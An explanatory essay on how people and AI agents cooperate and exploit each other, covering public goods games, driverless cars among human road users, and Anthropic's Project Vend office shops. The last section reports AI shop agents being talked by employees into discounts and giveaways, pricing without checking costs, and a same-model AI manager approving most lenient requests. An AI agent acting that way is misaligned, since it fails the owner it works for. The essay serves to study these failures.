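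In the public goods game, a selfish player always does better by giving less, but adding a target means that a selfish player should sometimes give a lot. Suppose a player has 40 units and the others will leave the pool 30 units short. Filling the gap leaves the player with 10 units for certain, while giving nothing leaves 40 units with a 90% chance of losing them, worth 4 on average. The player therefore does better on average by filling any gap smaller than 36 units.

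In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. If the group exactly meets the target and no one has contributed more than the risk times the starting amount (36 here), no player can gain by changing only their own contribution. Very unequal splits can therefore be stable, such as three players contributing 36 each and the other three only 4 each. The players who contribute most may be those the others can rely on to fill the gap.

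People often fail at this game. In the original experiment, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

### Delegating to agents

An AI agent can play this game on a person's behalf, which is called delegation, or alongside people as a member of the group. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested both, mostly with university students in Brussels.

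In one version, participants chose one of five programs to play all ten rounds for them. Three gave a fixed amount each round (0, 2 or 4 units). A "compensator" gave only when the others had given 10 units or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" agent gave only when they had given 10 or more. Participants saw neutral letters instead of these names. In another version, participants set the rules of their own agent, including its opening move and its response to high or low contributions. Nobody could change an agent once the game had begun.

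| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six agents chosen by people | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents customised by people | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation helps because it commits people to a plan. When others give little, someone who plays in person may become angry or afraid and stop giving, but an agent keeps following its rules. Participants also chose generous agents more often than a model of earlier human play had predicted. In an earlier version of the article, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), most participants said they had wanted the group to succeed rather than to maximise their own gain.

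The evidence that groups that delegated succeeded more often is weak. Four of the 12 human groups failed, compared with 3 of the 23 groups that delegated, and chance could easily produce that difference. The human groups also came from a previous experiment, so the researchers had not assigned people to the two conditions at random.

In a larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) ran 115 groups of four with a target of 80 and a risk of 50%. People who delegated made more non-zero contributions than people who played in person, but their groups were no more successful. When players could give 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units per round, 91% of the groups that played in person reached the target, compared with about half of those that delegated.

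People could not adjust the agents during the game, so some groups overshot the target and others just missed it. Delegation seemed to help people recover from failure. In an unexpected second game, people whose delegating group had failed raised their contributions, whereas groups that had failed without agents tended to give less than those that had succeeded. The lower risk makes the two experiments hard to compare, because at 50% risk a group does as well on average by giving nothing as by reaching the target.

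### Playing alongside agents

In the mixed groups run by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, three people played with three agents. The researchers took the agents' rules from successful groups in the customised version, hoping the agents would nudge people towards cooperation. The mixed groups succeeded 11 times out of 16, about as often as the all-human groups.

Participants knew that their group contained agents and saw what each member gave, but did not know which members were agents. Many wrongly believed that humans had contributed more than the agents. In the groups that failed, 12 of 15 people believed this, although the agents had given very slightly more. In the groups that succeeded, 16 of 33 did, although the agents had given about 8% more. People could therefore blame an operator's agents for a failure even when the agents did their share.

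These results can't show whether people contributed less because of the agents. The agents came from successful groups, so they were likely to contribute well whatever the people did. The researchers also didn't run the same mixed groups with the agents presented as humans, which would have measured a machine penalty.

### How people might adjust to reliable agents

*The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what could happen if people played with agents repeatedly. Groups of six play a single round. Contributing costs a tenth of a player's starting money, and if fewer than three players contribute, all six risk losing everything. The people in the model tend to copy whoever earns more, while the agents never learn. All the agents in a group contribute with a fixed probability, and otherwise none do, much like copies of one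 policy.

When the risk is high, people compensate for the agents. In groups with three people and three agents, people contribute if the agents are unreliable and stop if the agents are reliable enough to secure the target alone. Groups fail more often in a range between these extremes, because people contribute less before the agents are reliable enough to make up for it.

The payoffs suggest why. Suppose the risk is 90% and the agents contribute with probability p. A person's contribution matters only if the agents fail to contribute and the other two people both do. If each of those two contributes with probability x, contributing is worth its cost when

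(1 − p) × x² × 0.9 > 0.1.

When the agents contribute half the time, a person should contribute if x is above 0.47, but this threshold rises to 0.75 when the agents contribute 80% of the time. The three people would still be better off if they all contributed, since each would give up 0.1 to avoid an average loss of 0.18, but each now needs much more confidence that the other two will contribute. More reliable agents can therefore lead people to stop contributing even when the group still needs them to.

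In the model, the people never contribute when the group has four agents and two people. This result depends on the assumption that the agents all act together. Two people cannot supply the three required contributions on their own, and when the agents contribute, they don't need the people's help. If the agents decided separately, they would sometimes fall one or two contributions short, and the people might then have a reason to contribute.

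Agents help more when the risk is low. People in the model contribute little at low risk, so they have little effort to withdraw, and cooperative agents raise the success rate. In the model, adding somewhat cooperative agents always helps a team too small to reach the target, but at high risk, adding them to a team that could have reached it alone leaves the success rate the same or lowers it. An operator could miss this difference if it compares its mixed team only with a human team of the same total size.

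### Free-riding on agents that fill the gap

In the model, the danger is that people may give less to a joint effort because an agent will reliably make up the difference. This does not depend on a machine penalty, since people might do the same with an equally reliable person, even if they don't dislike machines or feel less guilty about cheating them.

In this example of the game, three of the six players are agents. Each player has 40 units, the target is 120 and the risk is 90%. Fair-share agents give exactly 20 units each. Gap-filling agents wait to see what the people give, then supply whatever is missing. The table shows the results when all three people give the same amount.

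| Each person gives | Each gap-filling agent gives | Each person ends with, beside gap-filling agents | Each person ends with on average, beside fair-share agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 4 |

With gap-filling agents, the group reaches the target every time, and people keep every unit they hold back. By the last row, the agents have spent everything. With fair-share agents, people who give too little cause the whole group to miss the target, and they lose most of what they saved.

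An operator that tracked only whether the group reached its target would see no problem in any of the gap-filling rows. Telling some people that the agents are AI and others that the same agents are human would also reveal little, because people could free-ride equally in both cases. To detect this kind of free-riding, the operator would have to compare how much people contribute with and without the agents, or how much they contribute when the agents fill gaps and when they don't.

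In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, a fully generous bot did not lead people to give noticeably less. That result does not count against this danger, because their game had no target and so no shortfall for the bot to cover.

AI agents can free-ride on one another in the same way. Huynh and colleagues had five current language models play the six-player game without any people. When playing with copies of itself, Grok 4.20 gave about 35 of its 40 units, far more than its share. A single copy of GPT-5.6 Luna gave only about 10 units beside five copies of Grok, half of what it gave beside its own copies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also gave less than an equal share, mainly because they stopped once the pool was full. These results are not direct evidence about people, but they show that the incentive to free-ride can reduce contributions even where human attitudes to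 machines play no part.

The same experiment shows that a group can fail when its members don't make up for one another's shortfalls. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, with each agent almost always giving exactly 2 units per round. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with Qwen3-235B, which usually gave nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of more generous models could make up the same shortfall. Operators therefore face a trade-off, because an agent that covers for others invites free-riding, but one that never does can leave the group a few units short of its target.

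There are signs that people respond similarly in the workplace. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites earlier findings that people reduce their effort when an AI system's predictions are confident. It also suggests that people may hand work to an AI more readily than to a colleague because they have no relationship with it to protect. Doing less can be a sensible division of labour rather than free-riding, for example when an agent can check a report well at little cost. It becomes a problem when the agent's help is expensive or limited, or when the result still needs human judgement that nobody is providing.

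### Why groups and pairs might differ

The group experiments differ from the pair experiments, and from each other, in what people could see and whom they could affect.

| Experiment | Did people know which member was the AI? | Could they see what each member did? | Could they treat the AI differently from the others? | Was there a machine penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game in pairs (Karpus and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, for responders | Yes | Large in the United States, not clear in Japan |
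| Common pot (Mutzner and colleagues) | Yes, when it was labelled as AI | No, only the total | No | None found |
| Target with three agents (Fernández Domingos and colleagues) | No | Yes | No, because they did not know which members were agents | Not measured |
| Bargaining in threes (Godazgar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 18% of earnings |

The AI faced a penalty where people could direct their behaviour at it, but not where everyone shared the consequences. This fits Mutzner and colleagues' explanation that seeing only the total made the AI's identity less important. But people in their experiment also could not harm the AI without harming two other people, which could itself explain the lack of a penalty. Showing each member's contribution would let people see what the AI had done, but harming it would still harm the others. If that matters more, an AI member of a team with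 a common pot would remain fairly safe from the penalty even when everyone could see what it did.

Mutzner and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma after the group game, and its results raise a doubt about both explanations. Defecting would harm only one other member of the group, yet people from groups with an AI label cooperated at least as often as people from the other groups. Perhaps habits formed in the group carried over, or perhaps these participants would not have penalised a machine in any setting.

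The difference between groups and pairs might partly be a difference between countries, since Karpus and colleagues found much less exploitation of machines in Japan than in the United States. The bargaining experiment and the pair experiments that found the largest penalty used American samples. In the common-pot experiment, only about 15% of participants were American, and 36% were South African.

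An experiment could separate these explanations by recruiting all participants from one country and running the public goods game with players shown either the total or each member's contribution. Some groups would share the pot equally, while in others members could also give to, or withhold from, particular players. The researchers would also need to vary the number of AI members, because they can learn little about teams with a majority of agents from groups of one AI and three people.

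Researchers need a dedicated experiment to test whether people free-ride on reliable agents. Terrucha and colleagues call for tests with human groups of different sizes, to compare adding agents to a team with replacing some of its members. The free-riding experiment should include some agents that make up any shortfall and some that contribute only their fair share, and the groups should play often enough for people to learn which kind they have. The model predicts that at high risk people will give less as the agents become more dependable. So far, this prediction is based on incentives and on simplified players that copy successful ones. Real people might keep contributing out of habit or a sense of fairness.

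## Driverless cars among human drivers and pedestrians

When two road users want the same stretch of road, they are playing something close to the game of Chicken. Each would like to go first, but both fare worst if neither gives way. Usually neither can be sure what the other will do, and the small chance of a crash keeps both careful. A driverless car that always yields removes that uncertainty, so anyone who knows its policy can go first at little risk. Since people take advantage of cooperative machines in laboratory games, many might do the same on the road.

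As Soni and Fox explain in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), pedestrians learn that they can step in front of a car that always stops, and the car then yields to one after another and hardly moves. Roboticists call this expected result the Freezing Robot Problem. Drivers can cause similar trouble without breaking any rule, just by being unhelpful. If a driverless car is waiting to join a line of traffic and each passing driver lets it in with probability q, an average of (1 − q)/q drivers go past before one makes room. That is 4 drivers if q is 0.2, 9 if it is 0.1 and 19 if it is 0.05, so halving q more than doubles the number of drivers the car must wait for.

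The car's passengers lose time, and so does everyone in the queue behind them, including people who would have let the car in. A driver who pushes ahead saves a few seconds and experiences almost none of the resulting delay, which makes this a social dilemma. If rides become slow enough, passengers will stop paying for them and the operator will lose the service.

This can happen only if people recognise the car, trust it to stop, and are willing to act on that knowledge. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

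### A cautious car on a one-lane bridge

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people in the United States played an online game in which they drove a virtual car across a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other side. Whichever car started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the self-driving car followed the right-of-way rule but backed off the bridge whenever a player drove onto it out of turn.

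Over 20 rounds, about 85% of all players forced the car to give way at least once when it had the right of way. Those in the control group who discovered that this worked tended to do it at every opportunity. They knew this was unfair, since only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, while 91% said the car had driven fairly.

This is exploitation, because the players expected the car to back off and counted on it. But no player faced a human driver, so the experiment can't show that people treat machines worse than they would treat an equally timid person. The car was also only a picture, so bullying it put nobody in danger and annoyed no passengers, and one player described the aim as being to "win" the game.

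### A marked car on the freeway

On real roads, the best-controlled evidence points the other way. Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) drove a Cadillac around a loop of Maryland freeways for *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On some trips the car looked ordinary, and on others it had a pod of equipment on the roof, "self-driving" lettering on its sides and rear, and an illuminated sign that read "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". A researcher sat at the wheel throughout, sometimes steering by hand and sometimes using the car's driver-assistance system with hands out of sight.

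The researchers counted a cut-in when another vehicle entered the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of the Cadillac. They counted it as tailgating when a vehicle followed less than a second behind the Cadillac for at least 20 seconds.

| What nearby drivers did | Ordinary appearance | Marked as self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in close, among vehicles entering the lane ahead | 11.8% of 431 | 13.5% of 869 |
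| Tailgated, among vehicles following | 11.1% of 675 | 12.2% of 1,448 |
| Looked at the car for over two seconds while passing | 2.9% of 1,200 | 29.6% of 2,558 |
| Moved a lane further away while passing | 2.5% of 1,231 | 4.8% of 2,686 |

Chance could easily account for the differences in cut-ins and tailgating. But drivers clearly noticed the markings, and many reacted cautiously. They took longer to pass the marked car and more often moved away from it. Among those who followed the marked car, fewer tailgated when the sign said the automation was on (9.8%) than when it said it was off (14.1%).

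The result doesn't rule out a modest amount of exploitation. If each vehicle counts as an independent observation, the cut-in rate around the marked car could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 percentage points lower to about 5 points higher. A 5-point increase would be nearly half the ordinary rate. Jenness and colleagues also collected their data in 2019, when nobody was testing driverless cars in the area, so very few drivers could have learned how such a car behaves.

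### More automated cars, and more experience of them

*Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) describes a driving simulator experiment in which 36 drivers made left turns and changed lanes in traffic where 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the other cars were automated and drove defensively. The researchers recorded how often the drivers turned left without yielding and how much distance they kept when changing lanes.

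The effect of the automated cars depended on how people normally drive. As the share of automated cars rose, aggressive drivers took more advantage of them in both situations. Moderate drivers did so only when changing lanes, and defensive drivers did not noticeably change their behavior in either situation. A minority of drivers might therefore cause most of an operator's delays, and an average over all drivers could hide the problem. However, the groups were small, with 36 people split among three driving styles, and they drove in a simulator, where misjudging a gap could not hurt them.

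It is also unclear how much of the change is exploitation. Defensive cars leave larger gaps, and turning into a large gap can be reasonable. The behaviour becomes a problem when the automated car has to brake or never gets its turn.

In *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and Lee (2025) interviewed residents of US cities where driverless cars operate. The most common reactions were to be more careful around the cars, to let them pass, and to wave or stare at them. But some road users cut the cars off, slowed them down or crossed recklessly in front of them. Interviews can't establish how often any of this happens, and people may be reluctant to admit to bad driving. Still, these residents had regular contact with the cars, and they described caution more often than the prediction would suggest.

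### Why a freeway and a city junction may differ

A single car on a freeway needs little cooperation from the drivers around it. The Cadillac mostly stayed in the right-hand lane, and anyone in a hurry could pass on the left. Cutting in closely would have saved a driver almost no time and could have caused a high-speed crash. At a city junction, two cars often can't both go, so one driver saves time by making the other wait. Lower speeds also make it safer to test whether the other car will stop, and pedestrians can test this too.

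People also need to know what the car will do. A lone car with unfamiliar markings might brake suddenly or swerve, so it is sensible to give it extra room. People have many chances to learn how a fleet's cars behave, and if the cars share one policy, what people learn from one applies to all. This could explain why drivers kept away from the Cadillac, while aggressive drivers in the simulator pushed ahead as automated cars became common.

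The Cadillac also never had to give up its turn at a junction, so the freeway experiment could not test the main prediction. The experiment does not cover truck platoons, in which several trucks follow one another closely to save fuel. A driver who merges between two of them widens the gap and reduces the fuel saving, even if the driver meant no harm.

Familiarity could also have the opposite effect. Once driverless cars are an ordinary sight, people may treat them as they treat other drivers, which includes sometimes waving them through. To test this directly, researchers could observe the same junctions as a fleet grows and record how often people take the right of way from driverless cars and from human drivers in similar positions. Some of the driverless cars would need to look like human-driven ones, to separate the effect of recognising the car from the effect of its driving style.

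### Losing the habit of taking turns

Automation might also change how drivers treat one another. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people steered small robotic cars over the internet. Each pair drove towards each other on a single-lane track ten times in a row, and they earned more the sooner they reached the far end. A car that left the track to let the other through slowed by 75%.

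In a repeated game like this, two people can do well by taking turns swerving. Suppose an unobstructed run is worth 10 points and swerving loses 4 of them. If they alternate, each gets 10 in one round and 6 in the next, an average of 8. If both swerve every time, each gets 6. If neither swerves, they crash and get nothing.

Some of the cars had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver did not. With it, two drivers who both go straight lose only the penalty for the automatic swerve, say 3, and earn 7 each. Going straight earns 10 against someone who swerves and 7 against someone who does not, while swerving earns 6 either way. The steering system in effect turns Chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, because each driver does better by never giving way, although both would earn more by taking turns.

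Other cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once but left the driver to decide who should go first. Half the pairs could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the percentage of rounds in which players gave way as part of taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
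| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Messages helped people take turns when they steered for themselves, but people with automatic steering seldom sent any. The habit of taking turns also seemed slow to form after people had driven without it. Another 15 pairs used automatic steering for five rounds and then steered for themselves for five more, and they gave way no more often after the system was off. There were too few pairs and rounds to show how long such an effect would last.

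When players could send messages, automatic steering raised their earnings despite the loss of turn-taking. They earned about 65 cents a round with it and 56 cents without assistance, because they drove faster and the automatic swerve cost them little. They also earned more than the pairs who had learned to take turns. Shirado and colleagues consider the lost opportunity for reciprocity a drawback, but a transport planner who cared only about journey times would have preferred the automatic steering.

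This experiment involved only human drivers with some assistance, so it does not measure how people treat driverless cars. But it suggests that cars that always yield may cause trouble, because they protect other drivers from collisions much as automatic steering did, and so remove one of those drivers' reasons for giving way. No one has tested whether people who get used to such cars would also become less considerate towards human drivers.

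### Driving more assertively

An operator can respond by making its cars less polite. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has done this in San Francisco. Its cars used to wait for others at stop signs and let almost anyone in. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that by late 2025 they were changing lanes in tunnels and pulling away as soon as a pedestrian had passed in front of them.

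Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said the change was necessary for expanding in a busy city because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Another Waymo manager, David Margines, linked assertiveness to safety, according to the local news site SFist. He argued that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what other people on the road expect.

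Neither manager said in these reports that people had been taking advantage of the cars. The change is therefore weak evidence that exploitation had become a problem, since a timid car can block a street even when everyone around it means well. One regular passenger told Bindley that her Waymo had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle, and assertive driving would help in such a case whether or not other drivers were selfish.

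Assertive driving should also discourage some exploitation, because people can no longer count on going first. An assertive car can claim its turn at a four-way stop, for example. But it still has to stop for someone who steps into its path, and people know this, so it can't deter a pedestrian who is determined to cross.

Soni and Fox have tested a more radical approach, in which the car keeps a small chance of not yielding. Their controller treats an encounter as a series of short games of Chicken. At each step, the car and the pedestrian choose to go fast or slow. As they get closer, the car becomes more likely to slow down, but it is never certain to, so the pedestrian always has some reason to yield. Because a car that occasionally hits people would be unacceptable, Soni and Fox suggest a much milder threat, such as coming uncomfortably close.

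In one experiment, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the contested moments. That figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer whenever the pedestrian won and further away whenever the pedestrian lost. The experiment also did not compare the vehicle with one that always yielded.

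The pedestrians involved in the experiment's three emergency stops said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the person who held the stop control, and would have been less aggressive without that protection. The other participants' behaviour fitted a model in which a collision was only as bad as losing three seconds. People who feel sure that a car can't hurt them seem willing to act aggressively towards it, which is a problem for any safe car.

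Assertive driving also creates problems for bystanders. A pedestrian told Bindley he was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate just after he had passed in front of it. Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped another Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. Ludwick pointed out that traffic rules can conflict, as when a delivery truck blocks the lane and a driver must either obstruct traffic or cross a double yellow line. But once a company lets its software decide which rules to bend, thousands of cars can repeat a poor decision.

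Waymo reports that its cars have had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers, and says that driving more like humans has made them safer still. The 91% figure does not show whether that change improved safety, because it compares the cars with human drivers rather than with how the cars drove when they were more cautious. SFist noted that it had not seen the data behind Waymo's claim that the change did so.

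### Cars that respond to other drivers

A driverless car can adapt how readily it yields to the driver it meets. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of automated car in virtual reality. Fifty drivers from New York City met them at junctions without traffic lights. One car always yielded and one never did. The third used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers, and repeatedly updated its decision about whether to go as the other driver sped up or slowed down.

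The responsive car was the least stressful and the most relaxing to meet. The car that never yielded was the most stressful, and 20 of the 34 people who commented on it called it aggressive. But people felt most hesitant around the car that always yielded. It approached the junction at a slow, steady speed, and some drivers couldn't tell whether it meant to stop. One driver compared this with meeting Waymos in San Francisco, where a Waymo and the driver's car would sometimes sit facing each other for up to 30 seconds.

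These results partly support Waymo's argument that assertive cars are easier to predict, since drivers hesitated less when it was clear that a car would go. They also suggest that an operator can get this benefit without the added stress. A different design for the yielding car, such as an early and complete stop, might have caused less confusion. Yang and colleagues reported only how drivers felt, so their results can't show whether people would exploit a responsive car less.

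Cooper and colleagues did measure exploitation, using a car that retaliated. With their second group of players, the car followed the right-of-way rule until a player bullied it. In the next round, it drove onto the bridge and blocked the way for 18 seconds, so the player could earn no more than 2 cents. If the player then stopped bullying it, the car went back to cooperating.

The researchers calculated this punishment by capping the player's reward and finding the car's best policy within that cap. A mild cap only required the car to cross first, while a strict one made it crawl across the bridge, which also delayed the car. Most players stopped bullying after a few rounds. In this group, 73% called their own driving fair, compared with 32% in the control group, and 85% still thought the car had driven fairly.

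The car also sounded its horn when a player bullied it and throughout the round in which it retaliated. Without the horn, players did not understand why it was blocking them. The control group's car never honked, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the honking and the delay, although players mostly mentioned the delay in their comments.

This would be hard to copy on a public road. Players met the same car 20 times, but a driver may never meet the same robotaxi twice. A fleet could use number plates to share a record of who had behaved badly, but many people would object to a company keeping such a record and acting on it. Blocking a street to punish one driver would also hold up the car's own passengers and everyone behind. A car can avoid most of these problems by responding only to how people behave in the current encounter. It can take its turn when someone hesitates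 and give way when someone is clearly committed to going first, though a determined driver can still force it to stop.

### Keeping people and machines apart

If driverless vehicles had their own lanes, drivers could not cut in front of them and pedestrians would have less opportunity to step into their path. Delivery drones are separated even further because they stay off the street for most of the journey. Separation does not depend on changing anyone's attitude, so it works even on people who want to exploit the machines or who object to them.

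The main drawback of separating driverless cars from other traffic is the space it takes. Waymo's fleet of about 4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas averages 300 per area, and a city would find it hard to justify closing a network of lanes to everyone else for so few vehicles. The lanes would be easier to justify if buses or other companies' cars could share them. Robotaxis also have to pick up and drop off passengers, usually on ordinary streets where other people are walking, cycling and parking. Drones have to land somewhere too, and moving traffic into the air would spread noise and the risk of falling objects to people who never agreed to either.

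A freeway is already a partly separated road, with no pedestrians or cross traffic, so a driverless car there avoids many of the encounters in which people might bully it. The car still has to deal with road crews and police officers, who can close a lane at short notice.

### Liability for traffic violations

The law already forbids much of the behaviour that would hurt a driverless fleet, such as taking another vehicle's right of way. Fines reduce the gain from exploitation, and in theory even an unlikely fine can be effective. If pushing in saves a driver five seconds and the driver values time at $20 an hour, the gain is worth less than 3 cents. A 1 in 7,000 chance of a $200 fine would outweigh that. Recordings from driverless cars could provide the evidence for fines.

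Real drivers don't calculate in this way, and heavy use of such recordings would turn a taxi fleet into a roadside surveillance system. Some apparent exploitation is an honest mistake. In the United States, when two cars reach a junction together and neither road has priority, the driver on the left should yield. Only 4 of the 50 drivers interviewed by Yang and colleagues mentioned this rule, and nearly all 50 went by who had arrived first. A driver who takes a robotaxi's legal right of way may sincerely believe the robotaxi was pushing in.

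Fines can't make people generous either, because no law requires a driver in a slow queue to let someone in from a side street. Liability therefore would not help the car in the earlier example that waits while 19 drivers go past.

Operators need to be liable too, especially if they set their cars to drive assertively. When the San Bruno officers stopped the Waymo that had made the U-turn, an employee apologised through the car's speaker and said the company would look into it. At the time, in late 2025, California police could not cite a car without a driver, although Bindley noted that the law was about to change. Without a penalty, a company could save time with illegal manoeuvres while other road users bore the risk. A penalty for each violation would make the company weigh that risk, but too heavy a penalty could make the cars overcautious again, so that they block traffic.

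### Robotaxi rules after November 2026

Regulators can also act against a whole fleet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted mainly because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The department also described a Waymo trying to pass police during a traffic break, when patrol cars weave slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind them.

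Waymo's cars had had trouble with construction zones for several months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, states that the cars could drive into these zones at speed because they failed to recognise them or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at least eight further incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but within days three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

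Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, although California's order applied only within the state. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time that year the company had halted freeway rides in California. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles.

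Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), published on 23 November, describes two recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the time of publication. The other concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who then became hidden from its view. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November. NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The cars continue to carry passengers on local roads.

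The regulators' stated reasons do not include people taking advantage of the cars. In the freeway incidents, people depended on the cars' cooperation, because road crews and police needed the cars to respect improvised arrangements. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is a social behaviour as well as a set of rules, and that a person who had never seen a traffic break would still know to stay behind the police car. The reports do not connect these failures with Waymo's assertive driving, but they show why making cars bolder is not enough, since a car has to be assertive with an impatient commuter and also give way at once to a patrol car weaving across the road.

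## Shops run by teams of AI agents

A shop agent that agrees to every request loses money, much as a driverless car that always gives way loses time. The shop agent may be easier to exploit than the car, because customers can talk to it, try one argument after another and return the next day with a better one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that lets AI agents run real businesses, have studied this since 2025 in Project Vend, a series of small office shops. At first one agent ran a shop alone. Later it had an AI manager and an AI colleague, so the project allows a rough comparison between a single agent and a team.

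### One agent in charge of everything

The original shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon's staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who started trying to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it.

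Anthropic reports that the agent refused to supply harmful goods, but customers talked it into giving them discount codes. Other customers then used those discounts to get their own prices reduced. The agent also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when almost every customer was on the staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

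Customers took advantage of the agent, but better behaviour on their part would not have been enough to save the shop. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, so the shop lost money on cubes even when customers paid the full price. Selling cubes below cost caused its steepest loss. The agent also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15.

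Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. An assistant can usually do well by giving the person it is talking to what they ask for, but a shopkeeper has to weigh that person's wishes against the interests of the shop, whose owner is not in the conversation.

### A manager and a merchandise agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shopkeeper later moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and got better tools. It could see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before placing an order. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. A third, Seymour Cash, became the manager. It set sales targets, and its rules required the shopkeeper to get the manager's approval for all financial decisions. The shopkeeper still could not pay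 suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase.

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved roughly 89% of the shopkeeper's requests to treat a customer leniently and turned down more than a hundred.

Anthropic gives the changes above but not the starting numbers, so the manager could have either saved money or lost it. A refund usually costs a shop more than a discount, because the shop gives up the whole payment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shop used to grant 100 discounts of $2, 10 refunds of $10 and 10 store credits of $10, at a total cost of $400. With those changes, the cost of discounts would fall from $200 to $40, but refunds would cost $300 and credits $200, so the total would rise to $540. If the shop had started with only 2 refunds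 and 2 credits, the total would have fallen from $240 to $140.

One of the manager's rules was that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%. That rule limits discounts but not refunds, which may be why the leniency moved from one to the other. Some refunds may have been deserved, for example when an order went wrong, so a high approval rate does not prove that the manager was too soft. The business started to make money, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager.

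### Why the manager was a weak check

Anthropic thinks the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A second opinion helps most when the second judge makes different mistakes. If the shopkeeper and the manager would each wrongly approve 20% of unjustified requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, 20% of 20%, or 4%, would get past both. But if the manager approved 80% of the unjustified requests the shopkeeper had already approved, 16% would get through, compared with 20% without a manager.

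An employee asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were keen to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. The manager agent had provided a second approval, but it didn't know about the law either.

The two agents also encouraged each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had chatted all night and drifted from discussing sales targets to "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

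A manager that ran on another company's model might make different mistakes, but it might not be much stricter. Anthropic suspects that training its models to be helpful led to many of the agents' bad decisions, and other companies train their models to be helpful too. After the shop's first phase, Anthropic warned that agents on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons and that the effects could cascade through an economy.

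### Procedures and separate roles

Anthropic counts fixed procedures among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, the shopkeeper had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date straight away. Under the new procedure, it had to research both before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but the shop could keep to them.

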